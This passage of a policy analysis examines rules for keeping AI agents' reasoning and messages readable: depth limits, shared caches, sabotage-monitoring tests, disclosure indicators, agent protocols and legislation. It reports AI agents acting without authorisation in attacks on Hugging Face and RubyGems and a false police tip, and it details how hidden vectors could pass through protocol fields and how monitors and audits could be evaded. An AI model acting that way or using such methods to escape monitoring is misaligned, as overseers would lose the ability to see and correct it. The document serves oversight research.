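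The rule would also catch some harmless designs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model runs two long normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers. Each routine adds about 100 steps to the model's depth, for a total of 12,200. A routine handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned values, so it could hardly conceal a plan. Redwood thinks a company could justify leaving such routines out of the depth count. That seems reasonable here, though each exception makes it easier for a company to argue for another.

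### Why shared caches escape a depth limit

Depth is the length of the longest chain of computation, so it barely changes with the number of agents that contribute. In a model with 32 layers, the keys and values stored at layer 20 depend on the 19 layers before it. If a testing agent hands its cache to a coding agent, the coding agent reads those keys and values in its own layer 20 and continues up to layer 32. The longest chain is still 32 layers, just as if the coding agent had read all the text itself.

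In the formula for transformers, doubling the number of tokens adds only one step per layer, or 32 steps in this case. Yet the coding agent may have received gigabytes of numbers that no person can read. Adding more agents hardly changes the step count, as long as each one passes on its cache and continues upward through the layers.

Other latent messages do add depth. A vector that leaves the top of the sender's model and enters the bottom of the receiver's adds a full pass. LatentMAS, the experimental system in which four agents share caches, would also exceed a strict limit. Each of its first three agents can take up to 80 latent steps, so the longest chain could reach about 240 passes before the last agent writes its answer. But almost all of that depth comes from the agents' latent reasoning. If they wrote out their reasoning and still shared caches, the depth would fall to about that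 of a single pass.

Redwood Research proposes another measure, the total arithmetic done by any group of models that interact without going through readable text. If 1,000 agents send each other written messages, each agent counts as a separate system. If they share caches, they count as one system that does 1,000 times as much opaque computation. This total also rises quickly as companies build larger models, so Redwood would use it mainly to detect large jumps, such as when a company first connects its agents without readable text between them.

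Redwood would prefer that developers avoid very deep models altogether, or at least avoid teams of models that communicate in opaque form. It warns that deep recurrent models may take a lot of research to build, but that connecting them afterward may be very easy.

### A test of results

An outcome rule allows any design, provided that overseers can be shown to catch its harmful behaviour. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, sets out the best-known version in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Companies would use a model internally only as long as it failed to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice.

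In the tests he has in mind, a model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as weakening a program's security while fixing a bug. A monitor of similar capability watches for anything suspicious. Testers push the model to do its best at the harmful task because they want to learn what it could do undetected if it tried.

Hubinger argues that companies' safety cases currently rest on the claim that models can't hide complex sabotage. He thinks neuralese matters mainly because it could make that claim false. Some defenders of neuralese expect interpretability tools to keep pace, and this test would let them show that they do. A company whose model failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger suggests starting with a joint statement or with disclosure, and says how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities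 is "probably the trickiest question".

A reply to Hubinger's post objects that a company would get its test results only after spending huge amounts of money and effort on a model it wanted to use. Its staff would then argue over whether the tests were fair and whether the latest monitoring tools were good enough, and the pressure would nearly always favour deployment. Undoing a change in architecture means retraining the model, so the company would be tempted to make a cheaper partial fix. A ban on loops would rule out such architectures before training began.

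Hubinger answered that a feature would be easier to remove once there was clear evidence that it was harmful. His critic doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because a new architecture might speed up the growth of hidden reasoning without an immediate jump. Suppose the longest task that models can do without written reasoning doubles with each generation, and a new design raises the growth to 2.5 times. After one generation the new design is 25% ahead, which could easily pass for noise. After four generations, the old design would have reached 16 times the starting point and the new one 39 times, and by then the company may have built its whole operation around the new design.

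The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage researchers already know to look for, while a readable chain of thought can reveal problems nobody expected. Even if a monitor catches all of 300 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, because a monitor that missed 1 in 100 would still catch all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The monitor in Hubinger's test also has to be the one the company runs, because a model could pass the test and still do damage if that monitor is off. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that OpenAI believes its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, but the system wasn't running.

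Another commenter welcomed the proposal because it would limit capability in general. Models can do more hidden reasoning as they grow, even without loops, so companies would have to improve their monitors to keep scaling. Companies may dislike the rule for the same reason. Hubinger's critic would combine the test with a commitment on architecture, or ask companies to publish their results instead of meeting a pass mark, which would give them less reason to game the tests. The combination seems stronger than either rule alone, because a ban on loops wouldn't stop a model from hiding its intentions in ordinary English, and a test of results may come too late.

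### Four hard cases

The rules differ in how they treat agents that communicate in unusual ways. The table lists a ban on loops separately from a ban on non-text messages because each covers cases the other doesn't.

| Case | Ban on opaque loops | Ban on non-text messages | Limit on depth | Test of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand in ordinary tokens | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since it adds no depth | Allowed if the monitor still catches sabotage |
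| Shared key-value cache | Allowed | Forbidden, unless the rule exempts some caches | Allowed, since it adds almost no depth | Depends on whether testers include teams of agents |
| Shared memory made of vectors | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden once the chain is long enough | Depends on whether tests last long enough for the memory to fill |
| Looped model that writes English messages | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed up to a set number of loops | Allowed if the monitor still catches sabotage |

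Only the test of results could stop agents from using shorthand that people can't follow. Redwood Research also considered requiring clean English but weakly opposes the idea, because it would give companies a reason to train their models' reasoning to look clean, which might make it less honest. Companies could run into the same problem with messages. Redwood also considered requiring that a model perform about as well when another program rewords its reasoning. It rejected this requirement because nobody can run the check before training, and frequent rewording would make models much more expensive to run. Rewording would probably cost less for messages, since agents usually write far less to each other than to themselves.

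A ban on non-text messages needs an exception for ordinary engineering. If two agents need the same 20,000 tokens of code, making each process the file separately would waste computation. The rule could allow an agent to reuse a cache only if any copy of the model could rebuild it from text in the log. That would permit caches of shared documents but forbid a cache that also reflects the sender's unlogged work. A strict exception would also rule out some of the reuse in methods such as RelayCaching, which saves time by reusing numbers that a sender computed in its own context.

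When agents share a memory made of vectors, one agent can read a vector, work on it and store a new one for the next agent to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of such a system as unlimited, because any stored item could be the product of an arbitrarily long hidden process. Redwood Research counts the longest chain of stored items, so a chain of 1,000 links with one pass each would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Redwood finds fast loops more worrying than slow ones, so it also describes a looser rule that would allow an opaque memory if agents updated it only once a day or once a week. That rule would still forbid the shared memory bank in *AI 2027* if agents updated it constantly.

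The case of the looped model that writes English messages is close to Astra's. A rule on messages would not affect that model, because its colleagues and overseers receive ordinary sentences. But the messages may leave out more of the reasoning behind them, since the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. A rule for agents that covered only messages would therefore miss the development that caused the alarm in September, and a rule on loops alone would not cover cache sharing.

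### What companies would have to disclose

Redwood Research has proposed a disclosure plan that doesn't depend on choosing one of these rules. Companies would do three things:

1. Report how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow, and have an outside evaluator verify the report.
2. Share their evidence on monitorability and let outside experts review it and run their own experiments.
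3. Publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that are never released. Redwood includes prototypes because a design is easier to abandon early, and because a report limited to products would arrive after companies had made the main decisions. Companies would also state roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes to designs that could increase hidden reasoning.

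Redwood thinks an evaluator may not need to see the architecture if it can interview employees and staff have a way to report false statements to it. This would protect trade secrets, but the evaluator would depend on interviewees being honest or on other staff being willing to contradict them.

A company could also measure how much a new design improves its models' abilities without written reasoning, and compare that with the improvement in their overall abilities. If abilities without written reasoning rise much faster than they did with earlier models, the design probably allows more hidden reasoning. An evaluator could run this comparison without knowing the cause, so it would help in cases like Astra's, where the company and its critics disagree about what loops have done. Redwood would like companies to focus the measurements on the most worrying hidden abilities, including how well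 agents can communicate in latent form.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* examines how much companies already publish. The original paper, accepted by a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, asked for four indicators and access to models' reasoning. The November update counts access as another indicator and expands it to include details of a model's architecture. The indicators were chosen from 21 candidates, which were scored on how informative, measurable and verifiable they were and how easily developers could report them.

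| Indicator | What the company would disclose | What the three leading companies do now |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for approved outsiders | Some have shared raw reasoning with evaluators under agreed terms |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, scored from 0 to 4 | All three report some evidence; Google DeepMind uses the proposed kind of score |
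| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text matches the real reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests; Google DeepMind has no regular report |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | All three report results, from different tests |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning | All three report results, from different tests |

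None of the three covers the full set, but each indicator has been reported by at least one company, so the information can be obtained. Comparing companies is much harder, because they define and measure the same things differently and mostly run the tests themselves. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doesn't want to prescribe particular tests, so that companies can adopt better ones and are less able to game them. That flexibility will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether one company's models are more monitorable than another's.

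Disclosure also has limited effect. OpenAI drew heavy criticism after reporting Astra's decline and released the model anyway. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* concludes that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Still, critics could make a case against Astra largely because OpenAI had published the results.

All five indicators concern private reasoning, so a company could score well on all of them while its agents exchanged caches. The audit would need a sixth indicator to cover messages between agents. Redwood's questions about latent messages, shared memories and caches would be a good starting point for it.

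### Checking the messages themselves

Public documents can't show what agents send each other inside a data centre. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore recommends that someone with deeper access repeat its audit, such as evaluators who work inside the companies or an Independent Verification Organization, an outside body that checks developers' claims. Several developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning in a pilot assessment. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning when an evaluator needs it for a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would generally try to share details of its architecture when they matter a great deal to a risk assessment, but warns that they could easily leak.

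Companies have other reasons to limit access to raw reasoning. Rivals could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Giving access only to a few approved evaluators reduces both risks, but the public then has to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

Cache sharing would be hard to detect from a report on architecture, because a company can turn it on in the software that runs its agents without changing the model. An evaluator would need to inspect that software and observe the agents while they work. A cache depends on everything a model has read, so if a coding agent received only the text in the log, another copy of the model that reads the same text should build almost the same cache. As one possible check, the evaluator could pick messages at random, rebuild the cache from the log and compare it with the one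 the agent used. A large difference would suggest that the agent had received something else.

A fairly small sample could be enough to find regular violations. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The comparison would be approximate, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. The company would also have to save the caches it used at least until the evaluator had chosen its sample, and each cache can take up gigabytes.

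Random checks work only if the evaluator can choose from all the company's agents. Otherwise, a company could show evaluators a team of agents that communicates in text while another team, on another cluster of chips, exchanges vectors. Evaluators inside the company could compare the number of chips in use with the number of agents in the logs, and staff could tell them about systems the company had not disclosed. These evaluators could also check much more often than the six-monthly reviews Redwood suggests. Frequent checks matter because companies are more likely to keep using text if they expect rivals to quickly notice a switch to vectors.

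## Whether developers, protocol bodies and governments could agree

Even a rule that evaluators can check needs someone to adopt and enforce it. Delaney and colleagues describe three ways to keep private reasoning readable: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that the choice depends on the size of the legibility tax relative to the benefit to society. If the tax is small, companies might keep a promise among themselves. A larger tax would call for a law, and governments that feared losing ground to other countries might want a treaty first. Shared protocols are another way to keep messages between agents readable.

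Neither industry norms nor the main agent protocols prevent a developer from letting its own agents exchange vectors, and published summaries of US state laws on advanced AI describe no rule against it.

### What developers have promised

The closest thing to an industry agreement is a brief that the Frontier Model Forum published on 27 January 2026. For private reasoning, it recommends that developers publish tests of how monitorable their models are, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, prefer architectures that need text for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

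The preference about architecture lasts only until interpretability methods give similar insight. The Forum judged that they did not yet do so, but it didn't propose who should decide when they do, so each company can decide for itself. The preference also applies only "all else equal", which is rarely the case, since a developer considers a new architecture because it expects a better or cheaper model.

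The Forum also accepts that other safety goals may override its advice. Its example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step of reasoning instead of only for the final answer. That may make models safer, but it involves training the chain of thought.

OpenAI, a member of the Forum, could argue that Astra complies because the model still has to write out long reasoning and the brief sets no limit on loops. When the reports about Astra's design appeared seven months after the brief, OpenAI's chief scientist restated the company's commitment to keeping chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). The norm was too loose for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken it, and it did not prevent the fall in monitorability.

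Researchers inside and outside the major developers had agreed on the general aim, but not on how many loops would be too many. The 2025 statement by Korbak and colleagues, which warned about latent reasoning, has 41 authors, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who all voiced concern about the Astra reports, are also authors.

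Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote that statement, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October 2026. Understanding AI reports that they had raised concerns about the legibility of the company's models. Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but they dispute its account.

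Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make a voluntary agreement harder to check. Redwood Research's disclosure plan, for instance, relies partly on employees telling an outside evaluator when a company's report is false. Employees may stay silent if they think their colleagues were dismissed for talking to evaluators.

### Promises under competition

In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies publicly supported slower AI development. Amodei called for independent evaluators with employee-like access, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments in an essay published on 12 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Altman promised to adopt the evaluators and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but wanted to work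 through the details.

These statements concern how fast models improve, not how agents communicate. But if companies keep the promise on evaluators, they will have much of what they need to check compliance with a rule on readable messages.

Competition can weaken such a promise. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but if every company takes this position, none of them will pause while the race is close.

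Anthropic has nevertheless accepted smaller disadvantages on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained leading model to improve the next generation. If effective computing power doubles every year, as the earlier estimate of the legibility tax assumed, a six-week delay is equivalent to losing about 8% of growth in computing power (2^(6/52) ≈ 1.08), near the low end of the range estimated for readable messages. However, a company can time a single delay to suit its schedule, whereas readable messages would reduce efficiency every day.

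In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can influence its rivals by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and sees it as a way to counter a commercial race to the bottom, which he considers very real. He thinks the approach works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

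The same pressure could help keep agents' messages readable, especially if customers also asked for it. But recruits and customers could read a company's published policy and not the traffic inside its data centres, so the company might get credit for a promise it had quietly stopped keeping.

Spending commitments, however, give developers a reason to resist such a rule. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it ($414 billion) non-cancellable. The piece treats this as a strong incentive against any pause. The commitments would affect a rule on messages differently. A company that has to pay for its chips anyway wants to get as much work from them as possible, and messages that take less compute would let it run more agents on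 the same hardware.

### The antitrust question

Antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or holding back output. Amodei thinks companies would need exemptions to coordinate in specific areas, and The Business Times reports that it isn't clear whether enforcers would allow coordinated pacing. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman thinks companies can address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

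Safety arguments may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court refused to let the society defend a limit on competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A pact to slow down AI could face the same objection, since its purpose is to make companies compete less.

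A shared rule on message formats would probably be easier to defend because it resembles a technical standard, and courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effects on competition. Companies could still compete on price, speed and quality. The legal risk would grow if a few large companies wrote the rule and used it to shut out a smaller rival with a cheaper method.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly objected that Amodei's plan would have a few powerful companies from one country agree on standards and speed limits. He said nobody should write rules for so important a technology "behind an antitrust waiver". An open standards body would answer part of his objection, because smaller and foreign companies could join. A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with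 each other.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Hassabis had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Such a body could test whether teams of agents stay monitorable. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She also wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities.

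### What the agent protocols allow

Two protocols now carry much of the traffic that agents send beyond their own software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, possibly at a different company. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that more than 150 organisations support A2A, which Google launched in April 2025. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. Both protocols have belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since 17 August 2026.

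Competitors can agree on message formats when each gains from being compatible. One foundation could now host a readability rule for both protocols, though neither protocol has such a rule yet.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every message to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a standard for writing requests and replies as structured text. An overseer can therefore see which operation an agent asked for and which reply belongs to which request, but the contents of a message can be almost anything. The 2025 revision added audio to text and images as permitted types (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and TurboMCP, a software library for the protocol, also supports embedded resources. A2A places similarly few limits on content, as the table shows.

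| Part of a message | What the protocol allows | How it could carry hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MCP result | Any JSON object, provided it names its type | As a long list of numbers |
| MCP error details | Additional data of any type | As a long list of numbers |
| MCP metadata | Extra fields under a company's own prefix | In a private field that only the company's software understands |
| A2A message part | Text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data | As bytes, or as a link to a stored cache |

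Suppose a testing agent sends eight hidden vectors through MCP. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes 8,192 bytes. Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, makes it a third longer, or about 10,900 characters. Eight vectors come to about 87,000 characters, a small file by internet standards. The log would contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, but nobody could read the message.

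Leaving out a special field for vectors would therefore not keep messages readable, because agents could put vectors in the general-purpose fields. Automatic checks wouldn't solve this either. MCP software has to support JSON Schema, a language for describing what a field may contain. A schema can require text and limit its length, but it can't reliably tell English from an encoded vector. A cap of 5,000 characters would block a whole vector, but it would also block a long contract, and a sender could get around it by splitting the vector into pieces.

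A better rule might apply to the receiving agent. Vectors are useful only if software inserts them directly into the receiving model, as the experiments on latent messages did. The protocol could require software to pass incoming content to the model only as ordinary tokens, or as images and audio that people can also open. Encoded vectors would then reach the model as a jumble of characters. The foundation could build this rule into the libraries that developers use to connect their agents, so many companies would comply without extra work.

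MCP has another gap that affects logs. Each request has to contain everything needed to process it, but when a task takes several requests, the sender can refer to stored information by an identifier. The log would then show the identifier, while the information stayed on a server in whatever format its owner chose. A readability rule would have to cover the stored information too.

Under A2A, companies already publish a card for each agent that lists the kinds of input and output it accepts, and many examples list only text. The foundation could make text the default and require agents to declare anything else, so that customers and auditors would at least know which agents to examine.

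Two companies could still add a vector format to either protocol without permission, because MCP lets third parties define extensions under their own names and A2A also supports extensions. Both protocols are voluntary, so the companies could keep using the extension even if the foundation refused to recognise it.

### Why a protocol stops at the company's door

According to its early official specification, A2A lets agents exchange information without access to each other's internal state. A later copy of the specification lists "Opaque Execution" among A2A's principles, meaning that agents don't have to share their thoughts, plans or tools. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent delegates a route to another company's agent. A2A covers the request and the reply, but nothing the second agent does in between.

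Suppose the second agent is really a team of ten agents that share caches. They work out the route in vectors, and one of them replies, "Take the coast road, which has no tolls." The exchange between the companies is readable and complies with A2A. A text rule wouldn't change this, since the ten agents communicate through their owner's software and don't need a public protocol.

Companies would probably resist a protocol that also covered messages inside their own systems. A2A leaves those messages out, which protects companies' trade secrets and lets them change their systems without consulting partners, and these are good reasons to adopt it. A rule about internal messages would also be hard to enforce, because a customer sees only the reply.

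A protocol rule would therefore mainly cover traffic that companies already have commercial reasons to keep in text. It could still help where those reasons are weaker, such as when two customers rent agents from the same supplier. Adopting a rule now would place almost no burden on companies, and it would make text the expected choice before suppliers began linking such agents through shared caches.

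### What existing laws cover

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These subjects don't include the format of agents' messages, so a developer could have its agents exchange vectors instead of text and still publish its framework and report its incidents.

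California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) may offer a starting point for agreement. It requires large developers to explain, in a framework, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could hardly explain this fully without describing how it monitors its agents. The state could recommend that frameworks also describe whether agents communicate in text, vectors or shared caches. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

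The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, mentions transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging safety measure, and specialised communication protocols as a possible way to make groups of agents safer. Both are suggestions, so a developer that signs the code doesn't promise to keep its models' reasoning or messages readable.

Lawyers have begun to argue more broadly that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make this case in *Suspicious Minds*, citing incidents in which agents acted without authorisation. These include the Hugging Face attack, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

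A law could build on that concern by requiring developers to keep records, without banning any architecture. American financial firms have to preserve their business communications, and regulators have fined them more than $2 billion in total for letting staff discuss business on WhatsApp and other unarchived channels. An AI law could likewise require companies to keep a readable record of the instructions their agents give each other. A company that wanted to use vectors would have to show that it could translate them into an accurate record, which current tools can't reliably do. The duty would also cover communication inside the company, which protocols don't govern.

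### What Congress might pass

Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton's (2026) *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, they will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

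Wiblin thinks overriding a veto would be hard at today's level of concern, or would require rules too weak to be very useful. He suggests starting with measures that already have bipartisan support, such as protecting model weights from theft, or attaching provisions to bills Congress has to pass. He also sees signs of broad support for mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These would indirectly help keep agents' messages readable, since investigators need records and employees are often the only people who know how a company's agents communicate.

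Several proposals could carry a readability rule, though none centres on one. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Rubio-Licht describes as requiring developers to embed outside evaluators. Amodei's five principles for legislation, published on 30 November, go further:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a new leading model or using it internally.
- Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and officials could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
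- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or officials could stop their training or deployment.

A requirement for readable messages would fit best under the last of these. A regulator could treat a team of agents that communicates in vectors as riskier than one that writes text, and require stronger safeguards for it. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, so California could adopt a stricter rule on messages even if Congress did not.

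Anthropic's earlier draft bill was much narrower. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to block the model. A switch to unreadable messages would not meet that test because the harm would not be imminent at the time of the switch, even if the switch made all three dangers harder to detect.

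The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended narrow federal standards in areas such as incident reporting, and promised to make the states' remaining role clearer. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that the draft was far from the "very strong federal standard" Anthropic had said should come in exchange for overriding state laws. He worried that Anthropic had presented a compromise as its opening position. Overriding state laws could particularly harm a rule on messages, because the states might be unable to fill the gap if Congress took over the subject without addressing readability.

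Others in Congress think pacing is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would prevent many of the systems that a readability rule is meant to oversee, but it faces the same veto.

### Governments as customers

A government can also set conditions on what it buys, usually without a new law. Delaney and colleagues include procurement among the domestic options. An agency could require any AI agents working on its contract to keep a readable log of their messages. Companies that wanted the contract would need at least one system that met this condition.

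A procurement condition covers only the work the government pays for. A supplier could run text-based agents for a ministry and latent ones for everybody else, including its own researchers. The condition would affect that other work too if suppliers found it too expensive to maintain two systems. That is unlikely with shared caches, which companies can turn on or off in software. It is more plausible when the difference lies in the model's architecture, because a separate readable model would need its own training run.

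Governments may also have other priorities. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 26 March, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. The case has added to the debate about who decides how the government may use AI, including in lethal weapons. The dispute shows that the executive branch is willing to pressure suppliers, but that pressure does not necessarily favour oversight, and suppliers can challenge it in court.

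### Agreement between the United States and China

A domestic rule could fail if companies or governments believed it gave a foreign rival an advantage. Amodei makes this argument about pacing. He fears that if the United States held back because it believed China would too, and China then defected, AI could give China geopolitical dominance.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a full pause would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

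A rule on readable messages would probably fall near the speed limit on this scale. Like a missile cap, it would leave both sides with powerful systems, and keeping messages readable appears to reduce performance only slightly. But it would be harder to verify than a missile cap. Satellites could count missile silos, while a data centre looks the same from outside whether its agents exchange English or vectors, so each country would need inspectors or trusted software inside the other's most sensitive facilities. A rule on released models would be easier to check, but it wouldn't cover the internal research agents that worry forecasters most.

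During the Chinese leader's state visit in September, the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline between Washington and Beijing and encouraged further cooperation on AI. The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could give both governments a practical reason to care about readable records. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, officials in Washington would need to explain quickly whether someone had ordered the attack, and a log that both sides could read would make their explanation more convincing.

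Delaney thinks a treaty would be difficult but possible if both countries came to see readable reasoning as important for safety and in their own interest. He and his co-authors want governments to develop ways of verifying compliance before they need them. That seems sensible even if no treaty follows, since domestic regulators could use the same inspectors and tools.

### Developers outside an agreement

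Open-weight developers, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Musk has proposed that leading American companies and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Even if those companies also agreed to keep messages between agents readable, their agreement would not bind everyone who had already downloaded a model.

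Whoever downloads a model controls the software that connects its agents. Even if the developer promised that its own agents would write to each other in English, a customer could download the model and link copies of it through their caches, using a method such as LatentMAS.

A ban on opaque recurrence would be easier to check for open-weight models. Anyone can inspect a published model's design, count its layers and see whether it loops, so the developer couldn't easily hide a breach. But inspecting the model doesn't show how users' agents communicate, because that happens on the users' own machines.

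A rule on messages between agents would have to bind those who run agents as well as those who build models. Cloud companies that host large numbers of agents would be a practical place to start. They could offer text-based connections as standard and require customers to declare any others, much as A2A could. This would still not cover a small business that ran its own team of open models. How much that would matter depends on what open models can do, but the most worrying forecasts involve hundreds of thousands of agents, and few organisations could run that many without a large data centre.
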